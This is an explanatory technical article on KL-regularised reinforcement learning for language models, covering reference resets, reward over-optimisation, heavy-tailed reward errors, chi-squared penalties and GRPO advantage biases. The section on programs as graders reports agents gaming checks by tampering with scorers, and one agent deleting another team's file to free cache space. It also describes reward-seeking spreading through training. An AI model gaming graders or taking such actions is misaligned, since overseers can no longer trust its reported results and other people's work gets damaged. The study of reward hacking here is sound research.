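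In the earlier example of three answers with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the exact update with $\eta = 1$ gives (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), while the Kimi loss is lowest at about (0.23, 0.32, 0.45), which is closer to the reference. The approximation matters less when $\eta$ is small, because the mean reward is then close to the correct term.

Huang and colleagues proved that this kind of update converges for a simplified class of policies. Their bound on the number of gradient steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for a version of REBEL that draws both answers from the latest policy. More recent methods such as OAPL and KARL (both 2026) instead estimate $Z_k$ from several answers to the same prompt, which permits larger steps but requires more samples.

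All these updates assume that each answer has a score. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces all three choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, in a version of the problem that also penalises departures from the initial model. Its algorithm, Nash-MD, mixes the current policy with the initial one and takes a mirror-descent step from the mixture:

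$$\bar\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}, \qquad \pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \bar\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta P(y \text{ beats } \bar\pi_k)}.$$

If the current policy is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and the initial one is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a mixing weight $\lambda$ of one half gives (0.28, 0.22, 0.50). Each update therefore pulls the policy partway back to the initial one. The last policy converges to the equilibrium, but the proof covers only policies with a separate probability for every answer, while the experiments applied a neural network version to summaries.

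### What a reference reset does

REBEL and the Kimi update measure each step from the latest policy. Other training programs keep a KL penalty from a reference model but periodically replace that model with the current policy. With fixed rewards and fully solved steps, the effect is simple to calculate. Two steps at penalty weight 1 give

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/(1/2)},$$

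which is the best policy for a single step at weight one half. In general, $k$ steps at weight $\beta$ equal one step at weight $\beta/k$. In the three-answer example, the second step reaches (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), and after ten steps the third answer has more than 99.9 per cent of the probability.

Repeated resets therefore stop the penalty from holding the policy near the initial model. The initial model still determines which answers have any probability, but the relative probabilities it gave them matter less with each reset. The reported KL divergence can obscure this change because it is measured from the latest reference. In the example, the second step's divergence from its new reference is 0.18, less than the first step's 0.32, but the policy's divergence from the initial model has grown to 0.92.

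*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) directly tests this equivalence. The researchers kept the original reference and reduced the penalty weight to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which has the same optimum as resetting if every earlier round has converged. This schedule worked better than a constant weight but not as well as resets. The researchers' explanation is that a reset keeps each round close to the previous round's policy, which a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model does not do.

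*Scaling Up RL* (2025) used resets to recover long training runs for reasoning. Continuing one run with unchanged settings led to a sudden drop in validation scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. In other runs, progress stalled and the KL divergence from the reference model jumped. The researchers then replaced the reference model and cleared the optimiser's stored state, which restored stability. Because they did both at once, the result does not show how much the new reference contributed.

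### Why a good starting model may not be enough

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for resets. An ordinary policy gradient weights each answer by its current probability, so a common good answer can gain probability at the expense of a rarer, better one. Suppose three answers have probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0. One gradient step of size 1 on the softmax parameters raises the expected reward from 0.865 to 0.876, but lowers the best answer's probability from 0.200 to 0.198. An exact mirror-descent step of the same size raises that probability to 0.222.

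In a problem that Huang and colleagues constructed, the best answer keeps losing probability until it is extremely rare, even though it starts with a probability of at least one in six. They call this coverage collapse. The number of gradient steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum then grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, although the gradients are exact and the expected reward rises the whole time that the best answer's probability is falling. Drawing a few answers from the original model and keeping the best would solve the same problem.

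A penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent the collapse. For the policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the penalty weight must be of order $\varepsilon$, which is too weak to protect the best answer. Resetting the reference model allows a strong penalty in each round, while the policy still approaches the optimum over successive rounds. In a small simulation with exact gradients, resetting every 100 steps avoided the ordinary method's long plateau.

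### The conditions in large networks

The theorem for resets allows for steps that are not fully solved, but the tolerance is very small. Over $T$ rounds, the KL divergence of each new policy from that round's exact solution must be at most

$$\frac{1}{64\, C\, T^2 \ln(eT)}.$$

For $C = 6$ and $T = 100$, this is about 0.00000005. If every round meets the tolerance, the final gap is at most $\ln(2C)/(\eta T)$, or 0.025 for $\eta = 1$. For at least 79 per cent of prompts, the probability of a best answer also never falls below half its initial value. Huang and colleagues recommend solving each round more fully, noting that common training programs take only one to four gradient steps per round and often omit the penalty.

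Exact evaluation is also infeasible in most applications. Geist and colleagues show that if value estimates are wrong by at most $e$, the long-run bound on the average gap is $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$. This matches the classical bound for greedy updates, so the KL penalty brings no improvement in the worst case.

Neu and colleagues saw a practical version of this problem in a small grid world, where an agent had to learn the effects of its actions from samples. With large steps, TRPO and related methods settled on a moderate reward near the start and missed a larger one farther away. With intermediate steps, they occasionally found the best path, which a method with a fixed uniform reference and a constant penalty never did. In language model fine-tuning, a program that scores finished answers avoids errors in their rewards, but it provides no information about answers the policy never produced.

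With neural networks, the bounds also depend on coverage again. When Agarwal and colleagues allowed for policies that cannot represent every solution, their bound gained an approximation error multiplied by a coverage ratio, and the rate slowed from $1/T$ to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Huang and colleagues derive coverage from the starting model, but their complete proofs require a fixed set of features. The reward must be linear in those features, as must the logarithms of the policy's probabilities, up to normalisation. In a full network, training on one prompt can change the answers to another.

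They also treat each answer as a single unit, and acknowledge that the importance ratio for a whole answer can be large. In their analysis of clipping, a penalty weight equal to the largest reward corresponds to a band from about 0.14 to 7.4 for that ratio, far wider than PPO's band of 0.8 to 1.2 for a single token. But the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so an answer of 1,000 tokens stays within the wider band only if the average token's probability changes by no more than about 0.2 per cent.

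## 2022–2026: what a KL penalty guarantees when the reward is learned

An improvement theorem applies to the reward that the algorithm optimises. If that reward is the score from a reward model, the theorem can guarantee higher scores but not better answers. Suppose the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in the earlier three-answer example come from a reward model, and the intended reward for the third answer is −1. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective raises the average score from 0.70 to 1.35 but lowers the average intended reward from 0.10 to −0.24.

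Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $r^*$ the intended one and $e = \hat r - r^*$ the error. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^*]}_{\text{true gain}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\hat r]}_{\text{gain in score}} - \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e]\big)}_{\text{growth in error}}.$$

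A reward error that is the same for every answer cancels out. Errors that inflate the scores of particular answers are dangerous because optimisation makes those answers more common. Levine and Abbeel refitted their learned robot model after every update, but the standard method for fine-tuning language models usually keeps the reward model fixed and relies on the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

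### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem by replacing human labellers with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised against the proxies using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold model let them measure the intended reward at every stage without human labelling.

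As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The formulas peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6. It correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods have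 optimised.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's built-in limit on distance from the old policy also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

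*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for these curves in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization.

The other extension concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

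$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The theorem assumes that the answers' true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and that nobody uses knowledge of the rewards to choose the comparisons. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 13.3 and the ceiling by only about a third. Past that point, moving further from the reference cannot raise the ceiling but can still exploit the proxy's errors.

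In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of sampled answers but did not train a policy, so their results do not settle what Gao and colleagues observed about PPO.

### Two bounds on the error

A bound on the growth in error would turn a gain in score into a guarantee about the intended reward. One such bound follows from the formula for the best penalised policy. Put the error in place of the reward and $1/t$ in place of the penalty weight. The formula then implies, for every $t > 0$,

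$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{te}\big]\Big).$$

This helps only if the last expectation is finite for some $t$, which requires large errors to become exponentially rare under the reference policy. Statisticians call such a distribution light-tailed. If large deviations are at least as rare as for a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm is at most $t\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e] + t^2\sigma^2/2$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ for a KL divergence of $K$ gives

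$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Aouad and colleagues use the same argument for the part of their upper bound that depends on $K$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the tails of the reward distribution to explain why gains in many experiments grow with the square root of the KL divergence.

The other bound replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in relative probability:

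$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

The growth in error equals the reference policy's average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)$ times the error's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]}.$$

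Here the tails do not matter, as long as the mean squared error is finite.

A numerical case separates the two bounds. Suppose a reward model is exact except for one garbled answer, whose score is 10,000 too high, and the reference policy produces this answer once in 100 million attempts. The mean error is 0.0001 and the mean squared error is 1. A test on 100,000 sampled answers would miss the fault 99.9 per cent of the time. Now let a new policy produce the garbled answer once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its KL divergence from the reference is

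$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.00000001} + 0.999 \ln 0.999 \approx 0.0105,$$

about as much as TRPO usually allows in one update. Yet the average error has grown by 10.

A trainer who took $\sigma$ to be 1 would have predicted growth of at most 0.145. Because this error is bounded, a valid $\sigma$ exists, but it is about 1,650 and gives a useless bound of 240. The chi-squared divergence is $0.001^2/10^{-8} = 100$, so the second bound is $\sqrt{100 \times 1} = 10$, which matches the actual growth. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to 0.01 would keep the growth to at most 0.1.

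The new policy is hardly worse than the old one, since only one answer in a thousand has changed. If the intended reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits any fall in it to $\sqrt{K/2}$, or 0.07 here, however bad the reward model is. A small KL divergence therefore rules out a large fall in the intended reward, but it doesn't make the higher score evidence of improvement. At a divergence of 10, which Ziegler and colleagues used as a target in 2019, the limit is $\sqrt{10/2}$, which exceeds 1 and so no longer rules out any possible fall.

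### Heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a theorem about cases like this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the reference policy's scores have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, then some policy can reach any target average score while staying within any KL limit, however small.

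The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, at a KL cost of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(\text{score} > t)}.$$

When $c = 10$ and the probability of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$, the exact KL divergence is about 0.02 at $t = 10{,}000$ and 0.0003 at a million, and it keeps falling as $t$ grows. If the probability is instead $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence stays near 10 whatever the threshold.

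When the intended reward has light tails, the KL bound applies to that reward too, so any gain in it must shrink to zero as the divergence does. The score can then grow without limit while the answers are no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove that if the error has light tails and is independent of the intended reward, then weakening the penalty makes the intended reward grow without limit, provided it has no upper bound. This result depends mainly on independence. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{(r^* + e)/\beta}$, which splits into one factor for the intended reward and one for the error. When the two are independent, the error's factor does not change how the intended reward is distributed.

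Real errors probably depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues show that it is not enough for errors to be unbiased. In their example, the intended reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model adds noise with variance 4 only when that reward is between −1 and 1. Among answers with ever higher scores, the average intended reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (They give the limit as 0, but the noisy answers with the highest scores have intended rewards close to 1.) They suspect that some such dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall.

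A proof that a bad policy exists doesn't show that training will find it. A run that samples a few hundred thousand answers would probably never produce the garbled answer in the example, and PPO cannot directly reward an answer it has not sampled. The risk is greater if a series of similar answers, each with a slightly higher score, leads towards it. Bounding the reward removes the problem in theory, but it can distort the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

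### Do reward models have heavy tails?

The direct evidence points mostly towards light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the chat model's texts looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

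They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model's probability of producing it was about $e^{-1340}$. Using it in 1 per cent of answers would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

These tests examine the score, but the theorem's practical importance depends on the error, which nobody can observe without the intended reward. Samples of this size also provide little evidence about events as rare as one in 100 million. A reward model with a finite input length has only finitely many possible scores, so it cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but the garbled answer shows that a bounded error can do the same damage. Pooling prompts may also hide the worst cases. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the tail as a property of each prompt and adjusts how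 aggressively it selects high-scoring answers to match.

### Guarantees from chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from an assumption that is easier to check than a small error. They require only that the proxy and intended rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$ under the reference policy's behaviour, and they define reward hacking as ending up with a lower intended reward than that policy. Measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the intended reward plus a remainder with variance $1 - \rho^2$. Applying the chi-squared bound to the remainder gives their theorem:

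$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, the proxy reward must rise by more than 0.3 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any gain in true reward. At that divergence the proxy can rise by at most 0.5 standard deviations, which would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.25.

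Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a certified gain may not exist. For answers to a single prompt, a small gain is always available if the score and the intended reward are positively correlated across those answers. Multiplying each answer's probability by $1 + cz$, where $z$ is its standardised score and $c > 0$ is small enough to keep every probability positive, raises the intended reward by exactly $c\rho$ standard deviations, where $\rho$ is that correlation. A correlation that arises only because some prompts are easier than others does not help, because the policy cannot choose its prompts.

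In the language model experiment, a large reward model supplied the intended reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives the median intended reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Training | Intended reward |
|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Proxy, KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

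Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, since a penalty that only stops the policy early is still better than letting it run until the reward collapses. But a trainer without access to the intended reward would have trouble picking the best penalty weight.

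The theorem measures divergence over the states and actions that a policy reaches, not just over its action probabilities. The two are equivalent for a single answer but not for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, slightly smaller doses in each state led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a bound like theirs.

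Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added a chi-squared penalty to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $z + \ln z$ and clips the resulting reward differences. The added $z$ term comes from the chi-squared divergence and penalizes large ratios more heavily. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.05, the best policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to 485 million under a KL penalty, but only by about 21 under the combined penalty.

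Their main example has four answers, two of them rare. Suppose people compare 100 pairs drawn from the reference policy in the table below. About 13 per cent of the time, neither rare answer appears in the data. If the trainer knows only that one of the rare answers is excellent and the other worthless, the data cannot settle which, and the learned reward may have them the wrong way round. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the best policies for that learned reward are:

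| Answer | Reference probability | Intended reward | Learned reward | With KL penalty | With combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common, mediocre | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.949 |
| common, bad | 0.490 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| rare, good | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| rare, bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.051 |

The reference policy's expected reward is 0.255. Training with the KL penalty lowers it to 0.002, while training with the combined penalty raises it to 0.474. A KL weight of 0.2 would have given 0.42, so the KL penalty can work here with a well-chosen weight. The combined penalty works with much smaller weights, which matters more as the dataset grows. Huang and colleagues prove in a more elaborate example that no KL weight matches the combined penalty's rate of improvement with more data.

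Their theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi'$. With a suitable penalty weight and $n$ comparisons, the shortfall in intended reward is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{\big(1 + \chi^2(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ bounds the reward differences that the policies imply, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, and $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. Like Kakade and Langford's 2002 result, the theorem depends on coverage, but only of the comparison policy, whereas DPO's guarantees require the data to cover every policy that training might select.

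The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The factor $e^{2R}$ is also large, about 22,000 if rewards range from 0 to 5. Huang and colleagues say that this exponential factor is intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, because people almost always choose an answer that is much better, so the data contain little information about how much better it is.

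A follow-up, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), applies the same idea without training. It proves that the reference policy's coverage of good answers and the reward model's mean squared error determine the best achievable result, however much compute is used. Ordinary best-of-$n$ can get worse as $n$ grows, but selection with a chi-squared penalty does not.

### The price for long answers

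Chi-squared guarantees need weak assumptions about the error, but they permit very little movement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work with Rényi divergences, a family that includes both measures. KL divergence is the member of order 1, and the member of order 2 is $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$. Since the divergence never decreases with the order,

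$$1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

At a KL divergence of 10 for a whole answer, the chi-squared divergence is at least 22,000. The chi-squared bound then allows the average error to grow to 148 times its root mean square under the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.8, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem would guarantee an improvement only if the proxy gained at least 89 standard deviations. If the error has tails like those of a normal distribution, the KL bound allows it to grow by only 4.5 standard deviations, but even that could exceed the whole gain in score.

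Longer responses make this worse. If every token adds 0.005 to the KL divergence and multiplies $1 + \chi^2$ by 1.01, then after 1,000 tokens the KL divergence is 5 but the chi-squared divergence is about 21,000.

Zhang and colleagues prove that Rényi penalties keep the expected reward finite for some heavy-tailed distributions where a KL penalty does not. In their experiments, Rényi penalties also kept the proxy and gold scores in closer agreement than a KL penalty did. Zhang and colleagues created the heavy tails by altering the scores or attacking the reward model with particular tokens, so the experiments show that Rényi penalties can help but not how often ordinary reward models need them.

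### Programs as graders

For some tasks a program can replace the reward model, for example by running tests on code or checking a final answer. A score of 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, and the program does not depend on a sample of human comparisons. But it can still pass an answer that does not do what the program's author intended.

With such a grader, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for every passing answer, so as the penalty weight approaches zero, the best policy becomes the reference policy restricted to answers that pass. Suppose the reference model cheats once in 1,000 attempts and its cheats always pass. If it also solves the task honestly 20 per cent of the time, cheats make up only 0.5 per cent of the final policy's answers. If the task is so hard that honest attempts succeed once in 10,000, cheats make up 91 per cent. The measured success rate is then 100 per cent and the true one 9 per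 cent, at a KL divergence of only 6.8. An improvement theorem for the measured reward would still hold in both cases.

Released models cheat on tasks with checkable goals. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent had to free space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs.

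The low rates show that frequent cheating is avoidable, but the tracker tests finished models, so it cannot separate the effects of better graders, KL penalties and other safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and researchers suspect training techniques instead.

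A simple calculation shows how training could spread such habits. If an update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, the average level of any trait $z$ initially changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \mathrm{Cov}(z, r).$$

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if it correlates with reward, even if the reward does not depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this prediction on a small policy with a separate probability for each answer. The reward depended only on a hidden quality, and the researchers varied how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no answer displayed the trait, training could not introduce it, so coverage limits the spread of bad traits as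 well as good ones.

Reward-seeking is one trait that could spread in this way. It means working out what the grader will reward and doing that, which can help on every task, unlike a habit suited to only one. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety lets it dominate even if it starts very rare. If the same holds for large models, adding more kinds of automatically graded tasks could strengthen reward-seeking even if each grader makes few mistakes.

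## 2024–2026: one reward per answer and no value network

Even with the right reward, an improvement theorem requires accurate advantages. TRPO's theorem requires them to be accurate in every state, while Kakade and Langford's requires accuracy only on average over visited states. A 1,000-token answer passes through 1,000 states, but the reward model or grader gives one number for the whole answer. PPO trains a value network to divide that number among the tokens. From 2024, many training programs dropped the network and gave every token in an answer the same advantage.

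### Four answers to one prompt

PPO's value network estimates the value $V$ of each prefix. A parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much PPO relies on these estimates. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is the change in estimated value that it causes. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final score minus the estimated value of the prefix before the token, so the network supplies only a baseline.

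REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is an older method that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models. It treats the whole answer as one action and compares its score $R_i$ with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of the whole group of $G$ answers and divides by the group's standard deviation:

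$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose the model in the station example writes the four answers below. The prompt has a value of 0.51, the prefix "left" 0.5 and the prefix "right" 0.8. The PPO column assumes a perfect value network and $\lambda = 1$. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for the first and second words, in that order.

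| Answer | Score | True advantages | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left right | 0.5 | −0.01, 0 | −0.01, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left straight | 0.5 | −0.01, 0 | −0.01, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right left | 1 | +0.29, +0.20 | +0.49, +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.41 |
| right right | 0 | +0.29, −0.80 | −0.51, −0.80 | −0.67 | −1.41 |

Opening with "right" is a good choice, but this batch doesn't show it, because RLOO's two estimates for that word cancel and PPO's nearly do. Over many batches the estimates average out correctly, because the model follows "right" with "left" 80 per cent of the time, and $0.8 \times 0.49 - 0.2 \times 0.51 = 0.29$. A single score per answer therefore gives advantages that are very noisy in any one state but can be correct on average. That would satisfy Kakade and Langford's condition if the trainer collected enough answers and tested each update on new ones.

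### Which steps bias the gradient

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The leave-one-out average meets this condition, but the group mean does not, because it includes the answer's own score. The effect is harmless. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage. With four answers, the gradient is a quarter smaller and points in the same direction, and a higher learning rate makes up the difference.

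Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a prompt, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage. If seven are right, an example that *What Broke & Why* (2026) also uses, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples every advantage. Prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore gain weight relative to those it solves about half the time.

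With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards turns the gradient of a prompt's success rate $p$ into the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is a different objective. Suppose an update lowers the success rate on one prompt from 0.50 to 0.40 and raises it on another from 0.98 to 1. The average success rate falls from 0.74 to 0.70, but the sum of the transformed rates rises by 0.08. Under an improvement theorem for GRPO's objective, this update would qualify as an improvement.

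GRPO also averages the loss over each answer's tokens before averaging over answers. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001. GRPO therefore penalises wrong answers less per token when they are long, and rewards correct answers more per token when they are short. Liu and colleagues remove this length normalisation along with the division by the standard deviation, and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

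Another widely used variant, *DAPO* (2025), keeps the division by the standard deviation but averages over all tokens in the group, so that tokens in long and short answers to the same prompt count equally. It also discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the remaining advantages are then biased, and that the division doesn't remove the bias. If the model solves a prompt once in a hundred attempts, a group of four that survives the filter almost always contains one correct answer. That answer's advantage before division is 0.75, although the true value is 0.99. But the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient. If the trainer replaces them with randomly drawn prompts and uses undivided advantages, the filter changes only the overall length of the expected step.

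PPO-style clipping also introduces a bias once the policy has moved. If the ratio for "right" reaches 1.25 in the station example, clipping removes the gradient from successful answers but not from failed ones. The average update then lowers the word's probability, even though its true advantage is positive. Clipping therefore moves some ratios back towards the band when advantages are noisy, which it would not do if they were exact.

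### The effect on length and accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter on five mathematics benchmarks without reducing accuracy. They also found the length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published objective does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried over the habit of averaging over length from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length.

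DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a pretrained model. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of emerging reasoning. The results of Liu and colleagues cast doubt on this interpretation. They argue that the length bias contributed to the growth, but their own measurements suggest it was not the main cause. Between the pretrained model and R1-Zero, the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206 characters and the average correct answer from 621 to 4,965, both about eightfold. The bias favours shorter correct answers, so it cannot explain why those grew just as fast.

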